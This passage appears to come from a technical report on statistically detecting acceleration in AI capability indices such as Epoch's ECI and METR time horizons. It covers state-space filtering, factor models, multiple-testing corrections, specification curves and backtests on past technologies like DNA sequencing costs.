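With low drift, the filter smooths away most of a real change. A year after the doubling, it estimates a pace of 20.7 with a standard error of 1.1, so its 95% interval excludes the true pace of 28. With high drift, it finds the new pace within eight months, but one lucky score can raise its estimate by almost half of the old pace. The standard error is also so large that the 95% interval still includes the old pace of 14, so the analyst can never be sure that the pace has changed. With the middle setting, the interval excludes the old pace after the third record on average, or six months.

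Even at the middle setting, a lasting jump can look like faster progress. A jump of 5.8 points, the size of Claude Mythos Preview's excess on the AECI, would raise the estimated pace to nearly 22 points a year by the second record, more than a true doubling of the pace would by then. Allowing shocks to the level reduces this error but slows the response to real accelerations.

In principle, an analyst can estimate the drift from the data by finding the value that makes the prediction errors as small and as random as possible. In a short series, the best-fitting value is often exactly zero even when the slope does drift, which statisticians call the pile-up problem. A fitted drift of zero is therefore poor evidence of a steady pace. Assuming normal errors also makes sudden breaks nearly impossible in the model. At the middle setting, a doubling of the pace between two records is a change of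 almost seven standard deviations, so the model spreads it over several records. An analyst who expects sudden breaks should use a distribution with heavier tails or a break hazard of the kind used in Bayesian changepoint models.

### Revisions

The *filtered* estimate of the pace on a given date uses only scores up to that date. The *smoothed* estimate also uses later ones, which help to show whether a high score was the start of something. At the middle setting, the standard error of the pace is 3.6 points a year when filtered and 1.7 once plenty of later data have arrived. The variance of the revision is the difference between the two variances:

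$$\sqrt{3.6^2-1.7^2}\approx 3.2$$

A typical revision is therefore about 3 points a year, more than a fifth of the pace. Nearly all of it occurs as the next four records arrive, within about eight months. During a steady period, upward and downward revisions are equally likely, but after an acceleration most are upward.

Smoothing spreads a sudden change over the dates on both sides, so the smoothed pace starts to rise before the real pace does and has made about half of its rise by the date of the break. If a smoothed curve starts to climb before the first reasoning models appeared, those models could therefore still have caused the acceleration.

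Better measurements only modestly improve the estimate of the current pace. Replacing the single score with an average of four independent ones halves the noise but lowers the standard error of the filtered pace only from 3.6 to 3.0. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether the pace has changed recently, and only later records can resolve that.

### Nowcasting with many series

Governments publish GDP quarterly and with a delay, whereas figures on jobs, factory output and sales come out every month. In the late 1980s, the economists James Stock and Mark Watson combined four such monthly series into an index of the current state of the US economy. They used a *dynamic factor model*, which in its simplest form is

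$$x_{i,t} = \lambda_i f_t + u_{i,t}, \qquad f_t = \phi f_{t-1} + \eta_t$$

Each series $x_i$ responds to a common factor $f$ with its own strength $\lambda_i$, called a loading, and has its own error $u_i$. The second equation describes how the factor changes over time. Stock and Watson later extracted factors from hundreds of series. In 2008, Domenico Giannone, Lucrezia Reichlin and David Small used about 200 series to estimate GDP growth in the current quarter, a practice economists call *nowcasting*, and updated the estimate with every data release.

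Their data had a ragged edge, because on any given day some series ran to the previous month and others stopped two months earlier. The Kalman filter handles this by skipping the correction step for a missing value, as if its measurement error were infinite. It treats a series that starts late or ends early the same way, provided the series overlaps with others for long enough to estimate its loading. When a new figure arrives, the nowcast changes by the difference between the figure and its forecast, multiplied by the figure's weight, so the forecaster can tell which release caused each revision.

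AI data have the same ragged edge. A capability index might cover a new model within days, and METR's time horizon might follow weeks later. If 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, a horizon interval as wide as Mythos Preview's implies an error of about 3.5 ECI points. Claude Fable 5's ECI score has an error of 1.8 points. If a model had both measurements, with these errors and independent of each other, combining them would give the horizon about a fifth of the weight and reduce the error from 1.8 to 1.6 points.

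An important limit of the analogy is that official statistics come out on a fixed calendar, while a benchmark score exists only if somebody chose to run the test and publish the result. Epoch AI's web page *Epoch Capabilities Index* acknowledges that developers may report only flattering scores, and says that Epoch limits this bias with its own tests and independent leaderboards. Such selective reporting would violate the filter's assumption that scores are missing for reasons unrelated to their values.

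### The ECI as a static factor model

The ECI already has half of this structure. Taking log-odds of its formula gives

$$\ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}} = \alpha_b C_m - \alpha_b D_b$$

so capability $C_m$ is a single common factor, and each benchmark's slope $\alpha_b$ is its loading. The second half, an equation for time, is missing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* states that the index makes no assumption about how capability relates to release date, developer or computing power. If someone shuffled all the release dates, every score would stay the same.

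The original version of Ho and colleagues' model did not assume that the frontier rises in a straight line, which is a strength when testing for acceleration. The frontier it estimated still rose in a roughly straight line.

A benchmark's slope determines how useful it is at each level of capability. In Epoch's fit, WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. A benchmark with a steeper slope therefore separates similar models better, but for a shorter time.

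Precision falls near the top of any benchmark. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on LessWrong, calculates that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would put a model at 161.6 ± 0.75 points, while a score of 95% would put it at 176 ± 4. The calculation assumes equal noise at every score, which the essay describes as unrealistic. Epoch's Bayesian version assumes that noise shrinks as scores approach 0% or 100%, which would reduce the error at 95% to about 1.7 points. How fast the error bars widen as a benchmark saturates therefore depends partly on the noise assumption.

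A perfect score is also a problem because its log-odds are infinite, so Epoch replaces it with 99.9%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a score of 99.9% taken alone would put a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, compared with 22 points for a score of 99%. A model's scores on other benchmarks reduce this effect, but Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of replacement value still affects the index. It matters most for strong models because they have the most perfect scores. Epoch includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so no model's position depends on perfect scores alone.

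### Adding an equation for time

A dynamic version of the index would give each developer, or the whole frontier, a hidden level and slope, and treat each model's capability as that level plus a deviation specific to the model. Its main output would be an estimate of the current pace of progress, with an error bar that accounts for the uncertainty in every benchmark score. Epoch now estimates each model's capability first and then fits trend lines to those estimates, largely ignoring their uncertainty. A dynamic index could also use models with only two or three benchmark scores, because earlier and later models would help estimate their capabilities.

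The same borrowing would make the scores less suitable for testing. A new model with few results would be pulled towards the old trend, which would hide an acceleration just when people want to detect it. If an analyst ran a CUSUM on these smoothed scores, their errors would no longer be independent, and the CUSUM's false-alarm rate would be wrong. An analyst who wants both the borrowing and a valid test should test for a change inside the dynamic model and keep publishing the static scores.

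Few researchers seem to have fitted state-space models to AI capability data in 2025 or 2026. Moss's Bayesian model of METR's tasks includes an equation for time, but the trend follows a fixed shape, such as a line or a quadratic, so the slope cannot drift freely. The closest work to a dynamic ECI is the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which gives every model four abilities instead of one. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without extra assumptions, repeated fits produced different sets of abilities.

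To fix this, they added two assumptions. The first ranks groups of human test-takers, so that an expert is at least as good as a generalist. The second is that each release tends to be better than its predecessor in the same product line, with a larger gain after a longer gap. With both assumptions, the runs yielded the same four abilities, and the model predicted left-out scores better. Four of the ten runs still placed the human groups and some older models differently.

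The second assumption resembles the slope in a local linear trend, but the model doesn't estimate a pace that changes over time. The researchers fit the trend afterwards, to the record-setting models of the latest year and a half. The ability they call Legacy QA shows the risk of assuming progress in advance. The eight benchmarks that most purely define it stopped in mid-2024, and no current frontier model has taken them. The estimates of this ability for recent models therefore come from the assumption that new releases improve, and any trend fitted to them would mostly reflect that assumption. The researchers sensibly left Legacy QA out of their forecasts.

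### METR's index and the top of the task suite

Kinniment and colleagues use a capability index, the MCI, alongside time horizons in METR's November update. Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, but nobody has timed people on most of the very long tasks. An index of this kind can place models on a scale of ability without that conversion to hours, though no index can make up for a lack of hard tasks.

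The reason is how little a pass reveals when the model almost always passes. With $n$ independent tasks of similar length, a success rate $p$ and log-odds that fall by $\beta$ with each doubling of task length, the standard error of the horizon, in doublings, is about

$$\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

With 30 tasks and METR's typical slope of 0.6, the error is 0.6 doublings for a model that passes 50% of the tasks, 1.4 for one that passes 95%, and 3.1 for one that passes 99%. The error in an ability index follows the same formula without the conversion to doublings, so it grows by the same proportion.

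Adding new tasks is the only real way to narrow these intervals. When METR added long tasks in January 2026, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended.

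In a factor model, new tasks are a series that starts late. We can compare their difficulty with that of the old tasks only through models that attempted both, and these models tell us little if the older ones fail all the new tasks and the newest pass all the old ones. The comparison then depends on a few models in between, and an error in it would bend the estimated trend where the two sets of tasks join.

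Some of the new tasks are too hard for every model. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A task that every model fails contributes almost nothing to a one-factor estimate, so the index depends mostly on tasks with many passes and many failures. At METR, these are mostly tasks that a computer can check. The index could therefore show rapid progress for years while the models made no progress on research judgement.

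### One factor or several

Much of the variation between models follows a single dimension. Ho and colleagues gave each model a single capability score, which predicted the logarithm of METR's horizons with an $R^2$ of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. The score also explained an average of 71% of the variation in performance on benchmarks with more than 25 results.

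The variation it leaves unexplained follows a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on a programming benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On a benchmark that involves recognising images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. An earlier analysis of nearly the same data, which Ho and colleagues cite, found that a second factor accounted for much of the remaining variation. Its author called this factor "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

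This specialisation has lasted. Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 2 points on the general index but trails it by 3 on software engineering, where Fable scores 167. Which company is ahead therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks. In a dynamic model, specialisation also means that errors persist from one release to the next, so averaging five Claude models on a coding benchmark does not remove an advantage they all share.

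The four-ability index predicted left-out scores much better than a single index did. But because the comparison includes people, it exaggerates how much AI models differ from each other. A single scale can't fit both puzzles that are trivial for humans and hard for AI and science exams that are the opposite.

Detecting acceleration depends on whether different abilities speed up together, which they can do even if models differ in their strengths. Suppose mathematics improves by 20 points a year and everything else by 8. An index that weights the two equally rises by 14 points a year. If new benchmarks shift the weights to 80% mathematics, the index rises by 17.6 points a year, although neither ability has accelerated. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2 in its comparison, which is some evidence against a shared pace, but that series is short.

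Epoch's separate indices for mathematics and software cannot show whether the field as a whole is progressing faster in one domain than in the other. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The indices can still show when a company pulls ahead in one domain.

Leaving out suspect benchmarks can also change the estimated rate of progress while barely changing the ranking of models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated a hidden quality score for AI models from 4,605 benchmark results and used it to track the price of AI at constant quality. The price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Zhu then excluded benchmarks flagged for contamination, where models may have seen the questions in training. The new ranking of models had an agreement of 0.998 with the original, but the annual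 change in price changed by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the original decline. The rate changed because it depends on the distances between models' quality scores, and removing the benchmarks changed those distances.

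## Judging many indicators at once

A state-space model combines many series into one estimate before anyone tests for a change. Analysts more often check each series separately to see whether any has sped up. If they test 20 independent indicators at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A report that one benchmark has broken its trend therefore means little unless readers know how many others the analyst checked.

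### Correcting for the number of tests

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of 20 indicators needs a p-value below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, however the indicators are correlated, but it reduces power. If an acceleration lifts an indicator three standard errors above its old trend, an ordinary one-sided 5% test detects it 91% of the time and the corrected test 58% of the time. Indicators that can't show an acceleration, such as saturated benchmarks, still count as tests and make the threshold stricter. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a finding that nearly half of sixty benchmarks had saturated.

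*Holm's method* gives the same guarantee and loses less power. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the *false discovery rate* instead, which is the expected share of reported changes that are false. Their procedure finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value satisfies

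$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\times 0.05$$

and reports the $k$ indicators with the smallest p-values. The table applies all three methods to ten invented indicators. The four it omits have p-values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.85.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.001 | 0.0055 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.090 |
| Bonferroni limit | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
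| Holm limit | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0083 | 0.010 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg limit | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.030 |

Without a correction, five indicators pass. Bonferroni keeps one, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four.

These methods need all the p-values at once, but AI benchmarks appear one after another. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, review methods that decide on each test as it arrives. Most of them treat the permitted error as a budget. Every test spends some of it, and every discovery earns some back. In the method called LORD++, the threshold for test $t$ is

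$$\alpha_t = w_0\gamma_t+(\alpha-w_0)\gamma_{t-\tau_1}+\alpha\sum_{j\ge2}\gamma_{t-\tau_j}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target false discovery rate, $w_0$ the starting budget, and $\tau_j$ the position of the $j$-th discovery. The constants $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\dots$ add up to 1 and divide each amount among later tests. Only discoveries made before test $t$ count.

The number of discoveries LORD++ makes can depend heavily on the order of the tests. With $\alpha=0.05$, $w_0=0.025$ and $\gamma_t=1/(t(t+1))$, it makes five discoveries if the ten p-values above arrive from smallest to largest. In the reverse order it makes none, because the threshold shrinks to 0.0002 over ten tests without a discovery. The standard proof that LORD++ controls the false discovery rate requires independent p-values. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends it to positive dependence between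 neighbouring tests, but AI indicators that reuse the same models can stay correlated for years.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) point out in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that under continuous monitoring, any rule with a finite average run length eventually raises an alarm even if nothing changes. All discoveries reported at that moment would be false, so the worst-case false discovery rate is 100%, however rare the alarms are. They propose limiting the error per unit of expected monitoring time.

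For example, an analyst might accept a 10% false discovery rate over an expected 24 releases, which allows an error rate of 1/240 per release. With one e-detector for each of ten indicators, the analyst would report a single rising indicator only when its betting total reached 2,400. If five indicators rose together, each total would need to reach only 480.

### Weak signals that agree

Corrections of this kind can also discard useful evidence. Suppose five indicators each have a p-value of 0.10. None is significant, but five mild signals in the same direction might be convincing together. *Fisher's method* combines $K$ p-values into

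$$X=-2\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln p_i$$

If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, $X$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2K$ degrees of freedom. In this example $X$ is 23.0, which gives a combined p-value of 0.011.

If the five indicators were copies of one measurement, the evidence would be a single p-value of 0.10, and Fisher's method would have counted it five times. With 20 copies, Fisher's method at a nominal 5% level would raise a false alarm 25% of the time.

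E-values avoid this problem. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) defines an e-value as a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A likelihood ratio is one example. You can read an e-value as the payout from a one-unit bet against "no change". If nothing has changed, it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, however correlated they are, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Multiplying e-values builds up evidence much faster, but is valid only if they are independent or if each bet is fair given the results of the earlier ones.

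Averaging e-values does not strengthen the evidence when several indicators agree. One valid conversion turns a p-value into the e-value $1/(2\sqrt p)$, so each p-value of 0.10 becomes 1.6. The average of the five is also 1.6, while their product is 9.9. Vovk and Wang prove that when the evidence counts against the null, no rule can improve on the average if it treats all indicators alike and stays valid under any dependence between them. An analyst who wants weak signals to add up therefore has to assume something about how their errors are related.

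### A change in one series or in all

The best way to combine series also depends on how many of them change. In *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, Xie and Siegmund (2013) compared several rules on 100 simulated streams with independent noise. They set every rule to raise a false alarm about once in 5,000 observations, then shifted the mean of some streams by one standard deviation.

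The maximum rule watches only the stream with the strongest evidence. A rule by Yajun Mei calculates a CUSUM for each stream and adds them up. Xie and Siegmund's own mixture rule assumes that each stream changes with probability $p_0$, here 10%, and adds up

$$\ln\big(1-p_0+p_0e^{\ell_i}\big)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the log-likelihood ratio for stream $i$. Streams with weak evidence contribute almost nothing, which keeps their noise out of the total. The table gives the average detection delay in observations.

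| Streams that change | Maximum | Mei's sum | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 31.6 |
| 5 of 100 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 10.4 |
| 10 of 100 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| All 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Taking the maximum across streams is the fastest way to detect a change in a single stream and the slowest when all streams change. For AI, the maximum would suit a speed-up confined to one field, such as mathematics, and a sum would suit a general speed-up. Mei's rule also allows streams to change on different dates, which would help if an acceleration reached programming months before other fields.

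*Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (Cao, Xie and Gebraeel, 2015) extends the mixture rule to streams that start to drift. A drift resembles an acceleration more closely than a sudden shift does. The method assumes that each stream has a known, constant mean before the change, so an analyst would first have to subtract each indicator's old trend. None of these rules has to identify which streams changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that identifying them can take more evidence than raising a general alarm.

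### The effective number of indicators

Unlike the simulated streams, AI indicators are not independent. They test the same models, often share benchmarks, and concentrate on skills that companies train for. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance.

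If $n$ indicators are equally precise and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, their average is as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent indicators. With $\rho=0.7$, 20 indicators carry the information of about 1.4, and adding more can never raise this above 1.43. For a change of slope with independent noise over time, averaging 20 independent indicators would shorten the detection delay by 63%. With a correlation of 0.7, it would shorten it by only 11%.

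If 20 normally distributed test statistics have a pairwise correlation of 0.7, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 24%, about the same as for five independent tests. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests is therefore stricter than necessary, but some correction is still needed.

The figure of 0.7 is also only a stand-in for the correlation between errors, because it measures whether models that do well on one benchmark do well on another. Two benchmarks that both rise over time will correlate strongly even if their errors are unrelated, and Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates its correlations. Epoch's published scores allow a rough check on the ten models released between June 2024 and November 2025 that set a time-horizon record and have an ECI score. Across these models, the correlation between the ECI and the logarithm of the horizon is 0.93,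 but it falls to 0.18 (95% interval about −0.55 to 0.75) after subtracting a straight-line trend from each. The errors may therefore be nearly independent, or as closely related as the benchmarks themselves.

This uncertainty matters for the claim that the ECI's break in April 2024 and the horizons' break in October 2024 corroborate each other. Of Epoch's 15 horizon records, 11 came from models that also had an ECI score, but only GPT-4, o1, o3 and GPT-5 set records on both measures.

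After correction for the search over break dates, the ECI's p-value was about 0.04. If the horizons alone gave the same p-value, the two together would give 0.007 if their errors were independent, 0.011 if the errors had a correlation of 0.18, and 0.029 if the correlation were 0.7. The second index adds some evidence in each case, but little at the highest correlation.

The similar dates are weaker evidence than they seem. Epoch AI searched for the ECI break over the middle 80% of its record dates, roughly January 2022 to August 2025. If a false break in the horizons were equally likely at any time in that window, it would fall within six months of April 2024 about 27% of the time. A shared measurement artefact would make agreement even more likely.

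### Analysis choices as hidden comparisons

An analyst who runs only one test can still have a multiple-comparisons problem. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) summarises the argument, known as the garden of forking paths, that if the data influenced the choice of test, the p-value is wrong even though the analyst never ran the alternatives. Someone studying AI progress has to choose a start date, a break date, which models to count and which scale to use, usually after seeing the chart. With three options for each choice, there are 81 possible analyses.

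Epoch's 17 ECI records show how much two of these choices matter. Each figure below is the slope after the split divided by the slope before it, with a separate line fitted to each period.

| First record included | Split at 8 April 2024 | Split at 12 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher (December 2021) | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 20 | 4.3 |

All six analyses find a speed-up, but its size ranges from 1.6-fold to 20-fold. The largest figure depends on an early slope drawn through only two models. Because the six analyses share most of their data, they could easily all show a speed-up by chance, so their agreement on direction is weaker evidence than it appears. METR's estimates for Anthropic also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis.

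A *specification curve* plots the results of every reasonable analysis in order of size, so readers can see all the comparisons. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposes this plot together with a joint test of the results, and applies both to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Across 1,728 analyses, the estimated effect ranged from one fewer death to 12 more, and only 37 analyses supported the claim with a significant result. If names had no effect, an average of about 86 analyses would be significant by chance.

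The joint test involved shuffling the names among the hurricanes, repeating all the analyses, and comparing the resulting curves with the real one. Release dates can't be shuffled this way without destroying the trend. An analyst of AI progress could instead simulate series with a steady trend on the real dates, run every analysis on each, and count how often the simulated curve shows at least as much acceleration as the real one. The result would still depend on whether the simulated noise fades or accumulates.

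The curve also depends on which analyses the analyst considers reasonable. *ForkSCOPE* cites a warning that collections of poorly justified analyses can become "black holes". Including weak analyses, such as the one with two early records, adds noise and makes a real acceleration harder to detect. The choices that matter may also be hard to list. *ForkSCOPE* describes a 2022 project in which independent teams worked on the same question. The differences in method that the organisers could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation in results.

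Some analytical choices affect the results far more than others. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reanalysed an earlier study in many ways, few of which reproduced its results. Decisions about how to model time strongly influenced the outcome.

*Pre-registration* removes the hidden comparisons by fixing the rule before the data arrive. For a CUSUM on the ECI, the analyst would publish the baseline records, the noise estimate, the size of speed-up to look for and the alarm threshold. In the trial on Epoch's frontier records, a small difference in the noise estimate determined whether the alarm went off, so an analyst who chose the estimate after seeing the data could have produced either result.

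A rule applied to one index will miss an acceleration that appears only in other indicators. To monitor 20 indicators and keep the overall average run length at 120 releases, each indicator needs an average run length of 2,400. By the cube-root formula, this increases the delay in detecting a change of slope by about 18% if errors are independent over time, and by about 63% if they accumulate. A fixed rule also becomes less sensitive as its benchmarks saturate, unless it specifies in advance how to replace them.

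Simonsohn and colleagues suggest pre-registering the whole specification curve, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice made in advance. Analysts can no longer do this for the 2024 break, because the data that suggested it are already public, but they can still set a rule for models that have not yet been released.

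## How trend methods have performed on past technologies

AI series are too short to show how often a trend forecast fails. Older technologies have decades of prices, so researchers can measure how large forecast errors become and how soon a break would have been noticeable. They do this with a *backtest*, also called a hindcast:

1. Choose a past date and hide all later data.
2. Fit the trend to what remains.
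3. Forecast the hidden values and record the errors.
4. Move the date forward and repeat.

Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves was a test of this kind. A strict backtest also excludes later revisions to the data. For example, METR's 2026 task suite lowered the estimated time horizon for GPT-4 and raised it for GPT-5. A backtest set in August 2025 that used the new figures would start from a steeper trend than forecasters had at the time.

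### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, backtested six formulas for the cost of a technology. They had 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of annual data each. The two best-known formulas are

$$\text{Moore: } c = a\,e^{-mt}, \qquad \text{Wright: } c = a\,x^{-w}$$

where $c$ is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, $t$ is time, $x$ is the total number of units produced so far, and $a$, $m$ and $w$ are constants. In Moore's law costs fall with time alone, and in Wright's law they fall with experience.

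Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but by a small margin, because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. If cumulative production grows at rate $g$, Wright's law with exponent $w$ predicts that cost falls exponentially in time at rate $m = wg$, as Moore's law does. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the errors of the two laws usually had the same sign and a similar size. The choice of law matters when production growth speeds up, because Wright's law then predicts that cost falls faster, although each doubling of cumulative production still cuts it by the same percentage.

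A formula that combined time and production fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. The choice among the other five formulas mattered little, since forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide the error band around such a forecast should be. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, whose shocks are permanent. The forecast for $\tau$ years ahead adds $\tau$ times the average past change to the latest value. If $z$ is the forecast error divided by the estimated size of the yearly shocks, its expected square is

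$$E[z^2] = \left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)\frac{m-1}{m-3}$$

where $m$ is now the number of past yearly changes used. The term $\tau$ comes from future shocks piling up. The term $\tau^2/m$ comes from the error in the estimated slope, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. The last fraction allows for estimating the noise from few data.

Farmer and Lafond used only six years of data for each forecast, which let them make 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts, probably because the yearly changes are not independent. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a share $\theta$ of each shock carry over into the next year's change. With $\theta = 0.63$, predicted and actual errors agreed well at almost every horizon, and a test of the whole error distribution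 did not reject the model.

The $\theta$ of 0.63 was chosen to match the forecast errors, so its fit is not a pure out-of-sample success. Still, a single value was not guaranteed to fit all 20 horizons at once. Averaging the estimates for the individual technologies gave a $\theta$ of only 0.25, which the same test rejected.

The next table applies the theory to a technology with yearly shocks of 15%, Farmer and Lafond's estimate for solar panels. Each entry is the factor by which the 95% band extends above and below the forecast. The columns with carry-over use an approximation that is less accurate for short histories.

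| Years ahead | 10 observations | 30 observations | 10, with carry-over | 30, with carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 4.5 |

Twenty more years of history barely improve a forecast for next year, but they make the ten-year band much narrower.

The formula can also be used to estimate how long a change of pace takes to stand out. Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster were also noisier, with yearly shocks about three quarters as large as the yearly improvement. If the pace of such a technology doubles after ten recorded yearly changes in cost, its cost will be two standard errors off the old trend after about three years, or seven with carry-over. A 1.4-fold speed-up will never reach two standard errors with ten past changes, because the error in the old slope eventually grows as fast as the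 deviation does. With 30 past changes and no carry-over, it would reach that threshold in about 26 years.

### Superexponential growth in information technology

Two years before their comparison of cost formulas, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, had asked whether progress in computing was exponential at all. They took six measures of data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of which began in the nineteenth century. Like Epoch's index trends, each series contained only record-setting points. They fitted

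$$\ln y = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\big(1+\lambda(\alpha+\beta t)\big)$$

which becomes an exponential as $\lambda$ approaches zero. If $\lambda$ is negative, it is a hyperbola whose exponent $B$ is $-\lambda$. The estimate was significantly negative for all six measures, even after allowing for errors that persist over time.

Two exponentials joined at a break also beat a single exponential on every measure, though the p-values for this comparison are probably too small if they do not account for the search for the break date. The two-exponential model had a better BIC than the hyperbola in five of the six cases, but the margins were too narrow to choose between them. The estimated singularity dates were too uncertain to be useful. A century of data was therefore enough to reject steady exponential growth, but not to distinguish a sudden break from continuous acceleration.

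The hyperbola predicts that doubling times will keep shrinking, but they have lengthened on the Top500 list, which has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. The speed of the machine in last place grew by about 90% a year until 2008, doubling every 13 months, and by about 55% a year over the following decade, doubling every 19 months. It was about 1.0 petaflops (a quadrillion calculations a second) in mid-2019 and 2.4 in mid-2025, a growth rate of only 16% a year and a doubling time of nearly five years. The list probably exaggerates the latest slowdown, because owners of many large AI clusters don't submit them. It is also not one of the six series in the 2011 study, but it measures much the same thing as that study's series for computing speed.

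How soon the 2008 slowdown could be detected depends on the noise in the data. If growth between lists varies by about 10% and the shocks accumulate, the last-place machine would have been two standard errors below the old trend after about two years, around 2010. With 20% shocks, falling that far below the trend would have taken almost 15 years. The list's compilers were pointing out the slowdown by 2014, and it has deepened since.

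Other slowdowns did not last. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) gives the example of optical photolithography, the printing of circuits onto chips with light, where performance seemed to flatten and then kept improving. It argues that short stretches of a noisy exponential often look like S-curves. It also holds that technologies improve at constant rates in the long run, which seems to contradict the 2011 result. Farmer and Lafond suggest that the two may be reconciled if Moore's law is a good approximation over periods of up to about 50 years but fails over longer ones.

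### Two accelerations

The clearest modern acceleration is in DNA sequencing. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to $7.1 million in October 2007, an average of 35% a year. Large sequencing centres then switched to a new generation of machines.

| Date | Cost per genome |
|---|---|
| October 2007 | $7.1 million |
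| January 2008 | $3.1 million |
| October 2008 | $340,000 |
| October 2009 | $70,000 |
| October 2011 | $7,700 |
| October 2014 | $5,700 |
| May 2022 | $525 |

Given only the autumn figures up to 2007, Farmer and Lafond's formula forecasts a cost of $4.6 million to sequence a human genome in autumn 2008, with a 95% band from $2.8 million to $7.7 million. The actual cost was less than an eighth of the lower limit. An analyst with quarterly figures would have noticed the break sooner, since the January 2008 cost was already about eight standard errors below trend. By October 2009 the cost had fallen almost fivefold from its autumn 2008 level, which ruled out a single jump.

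The cost of sequencing a genome fell 5.5-fold a year between October 2007 and October 2011, but only 22% a year from then until May 2022, which was slower than before the break. A forecaster who extrapolated the new pace from October 2011 would have expected a genome to cost less than $50 three years later, less than a hundredth of the actual cost. The acceleration was real and the test would have detected it at once, but the new slope predicted later costs poorly. Over decades, the episode looks more like a large level shift spread over four years.

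One such break also makes later tests less sensitive. The yearly shocks up to 2007 had a standard deviation of 0.18 in natural logarithms. Farmer and Lafond's estimate for their full sequencing series is 0.83, because it counts the break as noise. An analyst who used 0.83 would miss most later changes of pace.

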